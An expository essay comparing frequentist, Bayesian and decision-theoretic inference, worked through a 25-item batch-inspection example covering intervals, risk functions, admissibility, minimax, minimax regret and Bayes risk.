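# Frequentist, decision-theoretic and Bayesian inference: how they differ and what the loss function connects

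## What does each of the three approaches start from?

Statistical inference draws conclusions about a process or population from a sample of it. Statisticians have never agreed on what such a conclusion should consist of or what it requires besides the data. Frequentists judge a method by how it would perform across all possible samples. Bayesians start from a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and revise it when data arrive. Decision theorists, following the mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950), treat an inference as a choice among possible actions and assign a loss to each way of choosing badly.

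Many statisticians regard decision theory as a neutral basis for comparing the frequentist and Bayesian approaches, because its main component, the loss function, covers both every possible sample, which concerns frequentists, and every possible value of the unknown quantity, which concerns Bayesians. Spanos (2017) argues against this view in *Why the Decision‐Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*.

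### The model they share

An inspector decides in advance to draw 25 items from a large batch, finds 3 of them faulty, and wants to know what can be concluded about the batch. This is a standard problem in the literature. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, finds it both in the early work on statistical tests and in Wald's work, with the example of a lamp manufacturer who must decide from a sample whether to put a batch on the market.

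The fault rate of the batch, θ, can be any number from 0 to 1, and these possible values make up the *parameter space*. The *sample space* is the set of all results the inspection could have produced. If the inspector notes each item in order, there are 2²⁵ of these, more than 33 million. But for any given θ, two sequences with the same number of faults are equally probable, so the inspector loses no information about θ by recording only the count, which leaves 26 possible samples, from 0 faults to 25.

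A *statistical model* links the two spaces. It is a family of probability distributions f(x; θ) for the data x, one for each value of θ. If each item is faulty with probability θ, independently of the others, the probability of finding x faults in 25 is

f(x; θ) = C(25, x) θˣ (1 − θ)²⁵⁻ˣ,

where C(25, x) is the number of ways to pick x items out of 25. The *true value*, θ*, is the one whose distribution actually generated the data. Nobody knows it. All three approaches also take the model itself on trust: if faults come in runs because a machine drifts out of adjustment, independence fails, and every number below is wrong for all three.

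The same formula gives the *likelihood*, 2300 θ³(1 − θ)²², when x is held at the observed 3 and θ varies. A fault rate of 0.12 gives the observed count a probability of about 0.24; a rate of 0.05 gives it 0.09, and a rate of 0.30 only 0.02. These figures are probabilities of the data under each fault rate, not probabilities of the fault rates themselves. The area under the likelihood curve is 1/26, whereas a probability distribution over θ would have an area of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) notes that the hypothesis that makes the data most probable need not be the most probable hypothesis given the data.

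### The frequentist: nothing beyond the model

In Spanos's account, the frequentist relies on the model alone. The natural estimate of θ is the value with the highest likelihood, which for this model is the observed proportion, 3/25 = 0.12. The frequentist judges how good the estimate is by its *sampling distribution*, which is how the estimate varies over all the samples the model could produce at a given θ. If the true fault rate were 0.12, about 24% of samples would contain exactly three faults, and about 4% would contain none and so give an estimate of zero.

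A *confidence interval* turns this variation into a range of values. Kadane (2020), in *Exploration of Old Ideas*, a Bayesian's critique of the method, describes such an interval as the set of parameter values that a test would not have rejected. The Clopper–Pearson interval applies this method to proportions, and for a 95% interval the limit is 2.5% in each direction. If θ were 0.35, a sample with three faults or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time, so the interval excludes 0.35. If θ were 0.30, such a sample would occur about 3% of the time, so the interval includes 0.30. Applying the same test at the low end, with three faults or more, leaves every value from 0.025 to 0.312.

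The name of the interval matters because there are several ways to calculate one. A common textbook approximation, which treats the estimate as normally distributed, gives −0.01 to 0.25 for the same data, even though a fault rate cannot be negative. The model also doesn't determine the 95% level. The frequentist adds no further probability distribution, but someone still has to decide how much error to tolerate.

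### The Bayesian: a prior

The Bayesian adds a *prior*, a probability distribution π(θ) over the parameter space that describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the data. *Bayes's theorem* then combines the prior with the likelihood:

π(θ | x) = π(θ) f(x; θ) / ∫ π(θ) f(x; θ) dθ.

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution over θ given the observed data. The integral in the denominator only rescales the result so that the total probability is 1.

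The mechanism is easiest to see with two hypotheses instead of a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and who judges five cups correctly. Suppose she is either guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, or has some skill, with a 3/4 chance. An observer who doubts her gives skill a prior probability of 1/3 and guessing 2/3. Five correct answers have probability 243/1024 under skill and 32/1024 under guessing. Multiplying each by its prior gives a ratio of 243 to 64, so the posterior probability of skill is 243/307, or about 0.79, up from 1/3.

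For the batch, the Bayesian does the same arithmetic for every θ at once. A *uniform* prior spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by the likelihood leaves the likelihood's shape unchanged, and rescaling gives the posterior 59,800 θ³(1 − θ)²². This is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b), so the posterior here is Beta(4, 23). It peaks at 0.12, the frequentist's estimate, and its mean is a little higher, 4/27 or about 0.15. It puts 95% of its probability between 0.044 and 0.302, with 2.5% at each end. Bayesians call such a range a *credible interval*. The posterior can also be used to calculate probabilities that the confidence interval does not provide, such as the 0.74 probability that more than one item in ten is faulty.

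These results depend on the prior. An inspector who knows the production line well, and expects about 2% of items to be faulty, might start from Beta(2, 98). The same 25 items then lead to Beta(5, 120), with a mean of 0.04. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether this dependence is a strength, because the inspector's experience ought to count, or a weakness, because two competent people can read the same sample and reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four.

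### The decision theorist: actions and a loss function

A decision theorist who sees 3 faults in 25 items starts from the choices available and the consequences of a mistake. This requires a list of *actions*: the manufacturer may ship the batch, scrap it, or pay someone to test every item. It also requires a *loss function* L(θ, a), which measures how bad it is to take action a when the parameter is θ. Shipping causes a small loss if θ is 0.01 and a large one, in refunds and reputation, if θ is 0.25. Scrapping causes a larger loss if θ is 0.01, because more good items are thrown away.

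Estimation can be treated the same way, with numbers as the actions. Under *squared-error loss*, L(θ, a) = (θ − a)², reporting 0.12 gives a loss of 0.0064 whether the true rate is 0.20 or 0.04. A manufacturer who fears an underestimate more than an overestimate would want a function that assigns a larger loss to underestimates. The crudest loss function is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, which Wald (1949) uses as a simplified case in *Statistical Decision Functions*.

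In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, lectures given at Notre Dame in 1941, Wald (1942) calls the loss function the "weight function". He says that its form depends on the purpose of the investigation, and that choosing it is neither a mathematical nor a statistical problem. In industry, he adds, one can often state it in money.

In the same lectures, Wald shows why so general a scheme is useful. A manufacturer has to keep the quality of a product between two limits and wants to know from a sample whether it is below, between or above them. There are three possible answers, so this is not a test in the usual sense. It is not quite estimation either, because although the manufacturer could estimate the quality and see which range the estimate falls in, Wald denies that this is in general the best way to choose.

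A loss function alone is not enough to choose an action, because the loss from each action depends on θ, which is unknown. The decision theorist compares *decision rules*, functions that assign an action to every possible sample, such as "ship if there are at most two faults, otherwise scrap". With two actions and 26 possible counts, there are about 67 million such rules. Ranking them requires averaging the loss, and Hardt (2020), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Decision-Making*, describes two ways to do this for students at Berkeley. The frequentist averages over samples with θ held constant, which gives the risk function, while the Bayesian averages over θ with the observed sample held constant.

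### What a confidence level and a posterior probability assert

The confidence interval for the batch runs from 0.025 to 0.312 and the credible interval from 0.044 to 0.302. Only the credible interval, which is Bayesian, can be read as "θ is in this range with probability 95%", though people often read both that way.

To a frequentist, probability belongs to events that can recur, such as drawing a faulty item. The fault rate of this batch is a fixed number that either lies between 0.025 and 0.312 or does not, so the probability belongs to the procedure that produced the interval. Wald's lectures explain that one can speak of the chance that the interval will enclose θ only before sampling, while its end points are still random. Afterwards they are two particular numbers. If an inspector kept drawing samples and stated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the statements would be correct.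 This proportion is the procedure's *coverage*. For the Clopper–Pearson interval it is at least 95% whatever the true fault rate, and usually somewhat more, because the number of faults is always a whole number and the error rates therefore cannot be set exactly.

Kadane gives an example of a 50% confidence interval that, for some data, is certain to contain the parameter. Take two observations, each uniformly distributed between θ − ½ and θ + ½, and let the interval run from the smaller to the larger. The observations fall on opposite sides of θ half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence interval. But if they lie 0.8 apart, they must be on opposite sides of θ, since neither can be more than 0.5 from it, and the interval certainly contains θ. The confidence level is still 50% because it describes the procedure, though nobody who had seen the data would consider even odds fair for a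 bet on this interval.

Some frequentists object to the emphasis on repetition. Mayo (2012), in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"*, argues that low long-run error rates are necessary but are a by-product of the real aim, which is to find out how capable a method was of exposing an error in the case at hand. On this view, the sampling distribution is a way to assess the method that produced this particular result, much as one might ask how often a thermometer misreads before trusting today's reading. The probability still applies to the method, not to the hypothesis.

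A posterior probability is a statement about θ itself, given this sample. Bayesians usually interpret it as a degree of belief, so someone who accepts the model and the uniform prior, and has seen 3 faults in 25, should be 95% sure that the fault rate lies between 0.044 and 0.302. According to Kadane, Bayesians treat the parameter as random and the observed data as fixed, while frequentists treat the parameter as fixed and the data as random even after observation.

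However, a posterior probability comes with no guarantee about repeated sampling at a particular true value. Suppose the true fault rate is one in two thousand. Under the uniform prior, even a sample of 25 with no faults produces a 95% credible interval of this kind that starts at about one in a thousand. No sample of 25 can therefore give an interval that contains the true rate, so the coverage at that rate is zero. A Bayesian can answer that the uniform prior gives such tiny rates very little probability, and that the coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%. That is correct, but it worries a frequentist, who wants protection at the true value whether or not anybody thought it likely.

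### From Neyman and Pearson to Savage

Bayes's theorem dates from the eighteenth century, but the frequentist theory of testing took its modern form in the 1930s. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom lead to error in the long run, having given up hope that a probability calculation could show whether a particular hypothesis is true. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They wrote that the worse error depends on the consequences, as it does for a court that may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and they left the balance to the investigator. Estimation had a separate theory, largely the work of R. A. Fisher. Wald's 1939 paper brought testing and estimation together. According to Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, it already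 contained nearly all the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their present names. Wald's book *Statistical Decision Functions* followed in 1950. The approach gained acceptance slowly but steadily, according to *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. Neyman welcomed it, but Fisher rejected it as a distortion of scientific inference.

Wald was not a Bayesian. His 1939 paper uses a prior, but reluctantly, as Spanos shows by quoting it. Wald grants Neyman's objection that θ is an unknown constant, so that it makes no sense to speak of its distribution, and adds that even if θ did vary, there would usually be no way to discover how. He uses the prior because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems". The next generation of Bayesians did not share this reluctance. The main figure in their revival was the American statistician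 Leonard J. Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* first appeared in 1954. In the preface to the second edition, Savage (1972) explains that the first part of the book introduces the "personalistic" tradition, in which a probability is a particular person's degree of belief. Savage derived both these probabilities and a scale of utilities from the person's preferences among acts, so that the prior and the losses from error came from a single construction.

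## How does a loss function turn inference into a choice between rules?

Wald judged a decision rule by its loss averaged over all the samples the model could produce. This average depends on θ, so a rule that does well at one fault rate may do badly at another.

### From loss to risk

Suppose the manufacturer expects to pay $100,000 × θ in refunds if it ships the batch, where θ is the fault rate, and loses $10,000 if it scraps the batch. Shipping is then cheaper only if θ is below 0.1. One possible rule is to ship if at most two of the 25 sampled items are faulty. If the true fault rate is 0.05, the manufacturer ships after 87% of samples, which costs $5,000, and scraps after the other 13%, which costs $10,000. The average loss is about $5,640. If the true rate is 0.20, the manufacturer ships after only 10% of samples, but shipping now costs $20,000, and the average loss is about $10,980.

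Wald called this average the *risk* of the rule:

R(θ, d) = Σₓ L(θ, d(x)) f(x; θ),

where the sum runs over every possible sample x. The calculation holds θ fixed, so a rule has a separate risk at each θ, and together these form its *risk function*. The manufacturer can draw the whole curve before inspecting a single item, but doesn't know which point on it applies.

The average suits a manufacturer with hundreds of similar batches, because its total loss will be close to the average loss times the number of batches. Someone who faces the decision only once might care about something else. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) studies criteria that replace the average with a quantile, such as the median. At a fault rate of 0.20, the rule above has a median loss of $10,000, because nine samples in ten lead to scrapping. The one-in-ten chance of losing $20,000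 doesn't affect the median. Wald chose the average, and most later work has done the same.

### Estimates, intervals and tests

In decision theory, point estimation, interval estimation and testing differ only in their actions and losses, as Rougier (2017) explains in *Statistical Decision Theory*. Textbooks usually teach them as separate subjects.

In point estimation, the action is a value of θ, here a number from 0 to 1. Under squared-error loss, the risk is the sum of two terms, which Nobel (2025), in *Decision Theory Basics*, writes as

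R(θ, d) = Var(d(X)) + (E[d(X)] − θ)².

The variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The second term is the square of the *bias*, which is the gap between the average estimate and θ. Squared error is often a convenient default rather than a measure of anyone's actual loss. Rougier gives the example of the Netflix contest for predicting how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Rougier argues that Netflix would recommend only films for which it predicted five stars, so the harmful mistake is to predict five for a film that the customer then rates lower. The contest still used squared error, which penalizes predicting one star for a two-star film as much as predicting five for a four-star film.

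In interval estimation, the action is a set of values. If the loss is 0 when the interval contains θ and 1 when it does not, the risk is the probability of missing θ, which is 1 minus the coverage. But under that loss, no rule beats always reporting the interval from 0 to 1. Rougier therefore defines the loss as the length of the interval plus a penalty κ if it misses θ. If κ is 10, lengthening the interval by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a miss by more than one percentage point. Rougier admits that nobody really knows their own κ, and uses this loss only to find out what a good interval looks like.

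In testing, the possible actions are to accept or to reject a hypothesis. For example, a test might reject the hypothesis that the fault rate θ is at most 0.1 if the sample contains three or more faults. If the loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, the risk, or average loss, is the probability of being wrong. When θ is 0.05, the hypothesis is true, the only possible mistake is to reject it (a *type I* error), and the risk is 0.13. When θ is 0.20, the hypothesis is false, the only possible mistake is to accept it (a *type II* error), and the risk is 0.10. So a single risk function gives the probability of a type I error when θ is at most 0.1 and of a type II error when θ is higher.

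The two mistakes need not carry the same loss. *Statistical decision theory* (Kasy, 2026) sets the loss for a type II error to a number c instead of 1, which multiplies the risk by c wherever the hypothesis is false. The manufacturer's losses in dollars also depend on the fault rate, because shipping a batch with a rate of 0.11 is a trivial mistake and shipping one with a rate of 0.40 is not.

The same scheme covers both the manufacturer's three-way choice about product quality and larger problems. In another of Wald's examples, a statistician measures p quantities and wants to know which have a mean of zero. Each of the 2ᵖ possible answers is an action.

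### Three risk curves for one fault rate

With 25 items and squared-error loss, the obvious estimate of the fault rate is the observed proportion, X/25, where X is the number of faults. It is right on average, so it has no bias, and its risk is its variance:

R(θ, X/25) = θ(1 − θ)/25.

This is 0.01 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0036 at θ = 0.1. Taking square roots gives a typical error of ten percentage points when the fault rate is one half and six points when it is one in ten. Rates near one half are the hardest to estimate because the count varies most there.

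An alternative is (X + 2.5)/30, which is the proportion the inspector would get after adding five imaginary items, half of them faulty. This pulls every estimate towards one half, so the three faults in the sample give 0.183 instead of 0.12. Dividing by 30 instead of 25 reduces the variance to 25θ(1 − θ)/900. The average estimate is (25θ + 2.5)/30, which differs from θ by 5(0.5 − θ)/30, so the squared bias is 25(0.5 − θ)²/900. Adding the two gives

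R(θ, (X + 2.5)/30) = 25[θ(1 − θ) + (0.5 − θ)²]/900.

The square expands to 0.25 − θ + θ², or 0.25 − θ(1 − θ), so the terms in θ cancel and the risk is 6.25/900, or about 0.00694, at every fault rate. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, shows that if one adds *a* imaginary faults and *b* imaginary sound items to a sample of *n*, the risk is constant only when *a* and *b* both equal √*n*/2, which is 2.5 for *n* = 25.

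The Bayesian with a uniform prior reports the posterior mean, (X + 1)/27, which is the proportion of faulty items after adding one faulty item and one sound one to the sample. This estimator's risk is [25θ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/729, which equals 0.00857 at θ = 0.5.

| True fault rate | X/25 | (X + 1)/27 | (X + 2.5)/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0019 | 0.0027 | 0.0069 |
| 0.10 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 | 0.0069 |
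| 0.20 | 0.0064 | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |
| 0.30 | 0.0084 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0069 |

The observed proportion and the constant-risk rule have equal risk where θ(1 − θ) = 25 × 0.00694 = 0.1736, which is at θ = 0.224 and θ = 0.776. The constant-risk rule has lower risk between those values and higher risk outside them. When the uniform-prior rule is included, each of the three estimates has the lowest risk over some range of θ. X/25 is best below about 0.143, (X + 1)/27 from there to 0.262, and (X + 2.5)/30 from 0.262 to one half, with the same pattern in reverse above one half. An inspector can't use these ranges to pick the best estimate without already knowing which one contains the true fault rate.

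### Admissibility

We can compare some rules without knowing θ. An inspector could look only at the first item and report 1 if it was faulty and 0 if it was not. This estimate would be unbiased, but its risk would be θ(1 − θ), which is 25 times the risk of the observed proportion at every fault rate strictly between 0 and 1. A rule *dominates* another if its risk is at least as low at every θ and lower at some θ, and a rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. In his 1941 lectures, Wald made admissibility his first principle for choosing a rule and thought there was scarcely any argument against it.

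Requiring admissibility removes very little. Hoff shows that under squared error, any weighted average of the observed proportion and a fixed value strictly between 0 and 1 is an admissible estimate. Both (X + 1)/27 and (X + 2.5)/30 are averages of this kind, with one half as the fixed value. The observed proportion itself is admissible, and Nobel points out that an estimate that ignores the data is too. Kasy compares this to a familiar difficulty in welfare economics. If each value of θ were a person and risk were that person's hardship, an admissible rule would be a Pareto-efficient policy, one that nobody can change to help one person without hurting another. Many policies are Pareto-efficient, including very unequal ones.

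An admissible rule can also have higher risk than an inadmissible one. The inspector from section one who expected 2% of items to be faulty started from a Beta(2, 98) prior and reports (X + 2)/125, which is an admissible estimate. But if 90% of the items were faulty, its risk would be 0.50, compared with 0.09 for the inadmissible estimate of the inspector who looked at a single item.

Choosing among the admissible rules therefore requires another principle. Statisticians have proposed several, and they give different answers even for this small sample.

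### Guarding against the worst case

A *minimax* rule is one whose largest risk, over all θ, is as small as possible. The largest risk is 0.0100 for X/25 and 0.0086 for (X + 1)/27, both at θ = 0.5, while the risk of (X + 2.5)/30 never exceeds 0.0069.

No estimate has a smaller maximum risk than (X + 2.5)/30. This estimate is the posterior mean under a Beta(2.5, 2.5) prior, so under squared error it has the lowest possible risk averaged over that prior. Its risk is 0.00694 at every θ, so an estimate with a smaller maximum risk would have a lower risk at every θ and therefore a lower average, which is impossible. The same argument works for any rule that has constant risk and the lowest average risk for some prior.

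Wald preferred the minimax rule partly because its risk is often constant. When it is, a statistician can state the rule's exact risk without knowing θ, just as a confidence level holds whatever the true value is. He found it very reasonable for someone with a prior to minimise the average risk instead, but he still had doubts about priors. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), he recommended minimax in his 1950 book for cases where a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

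The minimax user needs no prior, but has to judge each rule by its risk at the worst value of θ, however implausible that value is. The Beta(2.5, 2.5) prior in the proof is *least favourable*, meaning that the best rule for it has a higher average risk than the best rule for any other prior. It gives a probability of under 2% to fault rates below one in ten, which is realistic for few factories. If the true rate is 0.05, the minimax estimate has more than three times the risk of the observed proportion, in exchange for a lower risk if the rate is one half, which nobody expects.

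The advantage also shrinks as the sample grows. With 25 items, the minimax rule is better than the observed proportion for fault rates from 0.22 to 0.78, but with 10,000 items it is better only from 0.43 to 0.57. The result depends on the loss function too. Hoff divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so a given error counts for more when the fault rate is close to 0 or 1. This is sensible if mistaking 1% for 5% is worse than mistaking 50% for 54%. Under this loss, the observed proportion from 25 items has a constant risk of 1/25 and is itself the minimax rule.

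Minimax thinking has nonetheless spread beyond statistics. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) traces its influence in econometrics and in robust optimisation, where engineers look for the design that does best under the worst parameter values.

### Averaging over a prior

The *Bayes risk* of a rule is its risk function averaged over a prior on θ, and a *Bayes rule* minimises this average. Bayesians favour this criterion because it weights the risk at each value of θ by how plausible they believe that value is. It also gives every rule a single number, so any two rules can be compared.

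Under a uniform prior, the Bayes risk is 0.00617 for (X + 1)/27, 0.00667 for the observed proportion and 0.00694 for the minimax rule. The first rule must have the lowest risk because it is the Bayes rule for that prior. Nobel shows that, of the other two, the observed proportion has the lower Bayes risk when n is at least 20, and the minimax rule does when n is smaller.

The differences are much larger under an informative prior. With the inspector's Beta(2, 98) prior, the Bayes risk is 0.00016 for (X + 2)/125, 0.00078 for the observed proportion and 0.00694 for the minimax rule, about 45 times the lowest. But if a broken machine had made 30% of the items in this batch faulty, the risk of (X + 2)/125 would be 0.051, six times that of the observed proportion.

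Using the Bayes criterion therefore requires defending a prior. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls Bayesian inference coherent and well motivated when the prior has a credible basis, but he thinks Bayesians have long struggled to say where such priors should come from. He quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger, who conceded that a Bayesian analysis with an inappropriate prior can be "terrible in a practical sense".

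### Regret

Minimax can give an absurd answer when some values of θ lead to large losses whatever one does. In the shipping problem, always scrapping the batch costs exactly $10,000. Any rule that sometimes ships the batch has an expected cost above $10,000 at some fault rates above 0.1. For example, the rule with the cutoff at two faults has a maximum risk of about $11,280. So the minimax rule is to scrap every batch, even after a sample with no faults. Savage objected to this in 1951. Manski quotes his complaint that, in some cases, no amount of relevant evidence would stop people who use such a criterion from acting as if they were completely ignorant.

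Savage's alternative is to compare each loss with the smallest loss possible at the same θ. The difference is the *regret*, and a *minimax-regret* rule makes the largest average regret as small as possible. For a choice between two actions, the average regret at a given θ is the probability of making the wrong choice times the extra cost of that choice. Always scrapping has a regret of $10,000 when the batch is perfect. Shipping after at most two faults has a largest average regret of about $1,280, at a fault rate near 0.155, where shipping costs $5,500 more than scrapping and happens 23% of the time. The largest average regret is about $1,800 with the cutoff at one fault and $2,600 with the cutoff at three, so two is the best cutoff by this criterion. It is also the common-sense cutoff, since two faults in 25 is a rate below 0.1 and three is above it.

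In estimation under squared error, regret equals loss because someone who knew θ could report it and incur zero loss. The minimax and minimax-regret estimates are therefore the same, (X + 2.5)/30.

Manski is the main advocate of minimax regret for choosing medical treatments and public policies. He argues that maximum regret measures how far a decision could fall short of the best one because of what the decision maker doesn't know. In common designs for randomised trials, a minimax-regret rule comes very close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, while a criterion that considers only the worst outcome leads the doctor to ignore the trial. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) extends the approach to treatments judged by a quantile of their outcomes.

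The standard objection to minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option that won't be chosen can change the choice between the others. Suppose a buyer doesn't know whether a batch is good or bad. Accepting it costs nothing if it is good and $6,000 if it is bad, while scrapping it costs $5,000 if it is good and $2,000 if it is bad. The largest regret is $4,000 for accepting and $5,000 for scrapping, so the buyer accepts. Now the supplier offers to take the batch back, free of charge if it is bad but with a $20,000 penalty if it is good. The lowest possible cost for a bad batch falls from $2,000 to zero. This raises the largest regret from accepting to $6,000, while scrapping stays at $5,000, so the buyer now scraps the batch. The buyer doesn't take the supplier's offer, because its largest regret is $20,000. Chernoff thought that no reasonable criterion should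 behave like this. Manski replies that it does no harm in itself, because a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated by another option. That is true, but the buyer would still have trouble explaining the switch.

### Restricting the class of rules

The older frequentist approach avoids weighing one value of θ against another. It excludes some rules in advance so that one of the remaining rules might be best at every θ.

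For estimation, the usual restriction is to *unbiased* estimates, whose average equals θ whatever θ is. In the fault-rate problem, this leaves only one estimate based on the number of faults, the observed proportion. The minimax estimate is badly biased at low fault rates, averaging 0.167 when θ is 0.10. But requiring unbiasedness makes being right on average more important than being close, and squared error does not. Accepting a little bias can lower the risk over a wide range of fault rates, as the uniform-prior rule does between 0.143 and 0.857. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, dropped what they called the "customary restriction" and compared estimates by their risk functions alone.

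For tests, Neyman and Pearson fix the probability of a type I error, often at 5%, and then make type II errors as rare as possible. Even then, one test can be better for some true values and another test better for others. Wald considers tests of whether a normal distribution with a variance of 1 has a mean of zero. One test rejects when the sample mean is far from zero in either direction, and another only when it is far above zero. With 25 observations and a true mean of 0.4, the one-sided test detects the difference 64% of the time and the two-sided test 52%. If the true mean is −0.4, the two-sided test still detects it 52% of the time and the one-sided test almost never. Neyman and Pearson therefore added a further requirement, also called unbiasedness, that for true values near the hypothesised one, a test must reject at least as often as it does when the hypothesis is true. The one-sided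 test fails this requirement, and the two-sided test is the best of those that meet it.

A fixed significance level does not depend on what the errors cost. In the shipping problem, a 5% test of the hypothesis that the fault rate θ is at most 0.1 rejects only after six or more faults, so the inspector ships a batch even after finding five. The largest regret under this rule is about $6,200. If the inspector instead uses a 5% test of the hypothesis that θ is at least 0.1, no sample can reject it, because even a sample with no faults has a 7% probability when θ is 0.1. The inspector then scraps every batch.

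This objection applies more to the 5% convention than to Neyman and Pearson, who let the investigator decide how to balance the errors. The cutoff at two faults, which minimises the largest regret, is also a test of the first hypothesis at a level of 46%. Wald found that if, at every level, a single test is the most powerful against all alternatives, the loss function affects only the choice of level. It determines how much evidence the statistician needs to reject the hypothesis, but not which samples count as stronger evidence against it.

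Manski applies this criticism to a trial of surgery for melanoma, which compared removing patients' lymph nodes with keeping them under observation. The investigators had planned for a 17% chance of missing a difference of five percentage points in survival. Since regret is the probability of an error times the loss it causes, Manski argues that they had in effect accepted a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. He and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to stay within that limit, whereas the trial enrolled 1,939. Their figure depends on the judgement that surviving with swelling after the operation (lymphedema) is worth a fifth less than surviving without it. Manski allows that putting the burden of proof on a new treatment may be reasonable when doctors know that the existing one works well. A loss function could also express that view by assigning a larger loss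 to wrongly abandoning the existing treatment than to wrongly keeping it.

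## Why is the loss function said to connect the two camps?

For any decision rule d, the losses L(θ, d(x)) form a table with a row for each parameter value θ and a column for each sample x. A frequentist averages along one row, weighting each sample by its probability f(x; θ), and a Bayesian averages down the column of the observed sample, weighting each θ by its posterior probability.

Spanos traces the claim that this makes decision theory neutral ground to three textbooks: James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis*, Anthony O'Hagan's *Bayesian Inference* and Christian Robert's *The Bayesian Choice*. He links the argument about the table to Robert in particular, and summarises it with two quantifiers. The frequentist's is "for all x", because the sampling distribution covers every possible sample, and the Bayesian's is "for all θ", because the posterior covers every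 parameter value. Since a Bayesian analysis uses only the sample that occurred, a loss defined for all samples seems to add what a frequentist would find missing from it. O'Hagan makes the more modest case that decision theory is worth studying because it shows how far the usual frequentist estimates, intervals and tests have a Bayesian interpretation. Spanos rejects the argument because he thinks frequentists care about the true value of θ, not all its values.

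### One table, two averages

*Bayesian Statistics* (Robert, 2006), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example that can be restated in terms of the batch. The inspector knows that the fault rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, looks at a single item, and has to report one of the two rates. The loss is 2 for reporting 0.5 when the rate is 0.1, 1 for reporting 0.1 when the rate is 0.5, and 0 for a correct report. The natural rule is to report 0.1 if the item is sound and 0.5 if it is faulty.

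If the rate is 0.1, the item is faulty 10% of the time, so the rule's risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the rate is 0.5, the item is sound half the time, so the risk is 0.5. The frequentist uses these two risks to evaluate the rule. A Bayesian who starts with equal prior probabilities instead calculates the expected loss after seeing the item. After a sound item, the posterior probability of the higher rate is 0.25/0.70, or 0.357, which is also the expected loss from reporting 0.1. After a faulty item, the posterior probability of the lower rate is 0.05/0.30, or 0.167, and the expected loss from reporting 0.5 is twice that, or 0.333.

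To see how the two pairs of numbers are related, multiply each loss by the joint probability of its row and column:

| | Sound item | Faulty item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1 | 0 × 0.45 = 0 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rate 0.5 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The row totals are the frequentist's risks, 0.2 and 0.5, each multiplied by the prior probability of 1/2. The column totals are the Bayesian's expected losses, 0.357 and 0.333, multiplied by the probabilities of seeing a sound item (0.70) and a faulty one (0.30). Both sets of totals add up to 0.35, the Bayes risk of the rule.

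### The identity behind the argument

The general version replaces the sums with integrals. The Bayes risk is the risk function averaged over the prior:

∫ [ ∫ L(θ, d(x)) f(x; θ) dx ] π(θ) dθ.

Bayes's theorem implies that f(x; θ) π(θ) = π(θ | x) m(x), where m(x) is the probability of the sample x averaged over the prior. Substituting this and swapping the order of integration gives

∫ [ ∫ L(θ, d(x)) π(θ | x) dθ ] m(x) dx.

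The inner integral is now the posterior expected loss of the action d(x). The rule does not affect m(x), and its action for one sample does not constrain its action for another. Choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss for each sample therefore minimises the whole integral. Robert concludes that "both approaches give the same estimator".

This makes the Bayesian's task much easier. The manufacturer can find the rule with the lowest Bayes risk, among about 67 million rules for shipping or scrapping the batch, by making only 26 separate choices between two actions. After observing the sample, the manufacturer needs to make only one of those choices.

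The estimate (X + 1)/27, the posterior mean under a uniform prior, provides a check. Its risk function is [25θ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/729. Under that prior, θ(1 − θ) averages 1/6 and (1 − 2θ)² averages 1/3, so the Bayes risk is (25/6 + 1/3)/729 = 4.5/729 = 1/162, or 0.00617.

The other route starts from the posterior after x faults, which is Beta(x + 1, 26 − x). Under squared-error loss, the posterior expected loss of reporting the mean is the posterior variance, (x + 1)(26 − x)/20,412. This is 0.0013 after no faults, 0.0045 after three and 0.0089 after twelve. The uniform prior makes all 26 counts equally probable, so the Bayes risk is the plain average of the 26 variances. The products (x + 1)(26 − x) add up to 3,276 and average 126, so the Bayes risk is 126/20,412, which is again 1/162.

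The two routes can give different answers when a statistician restricts the class of rules. Unbiasedness, for example, is a condition on a rule's average over all samples, so the report for each sample can't be chosen separately. The only unbiased rule is X/25. Under the uniform prior, the best report for a count x is (x + 1)/27, which equals x/25 only at x = 12.5, so X/25 isn't the best report for any of the 26 possible counts.

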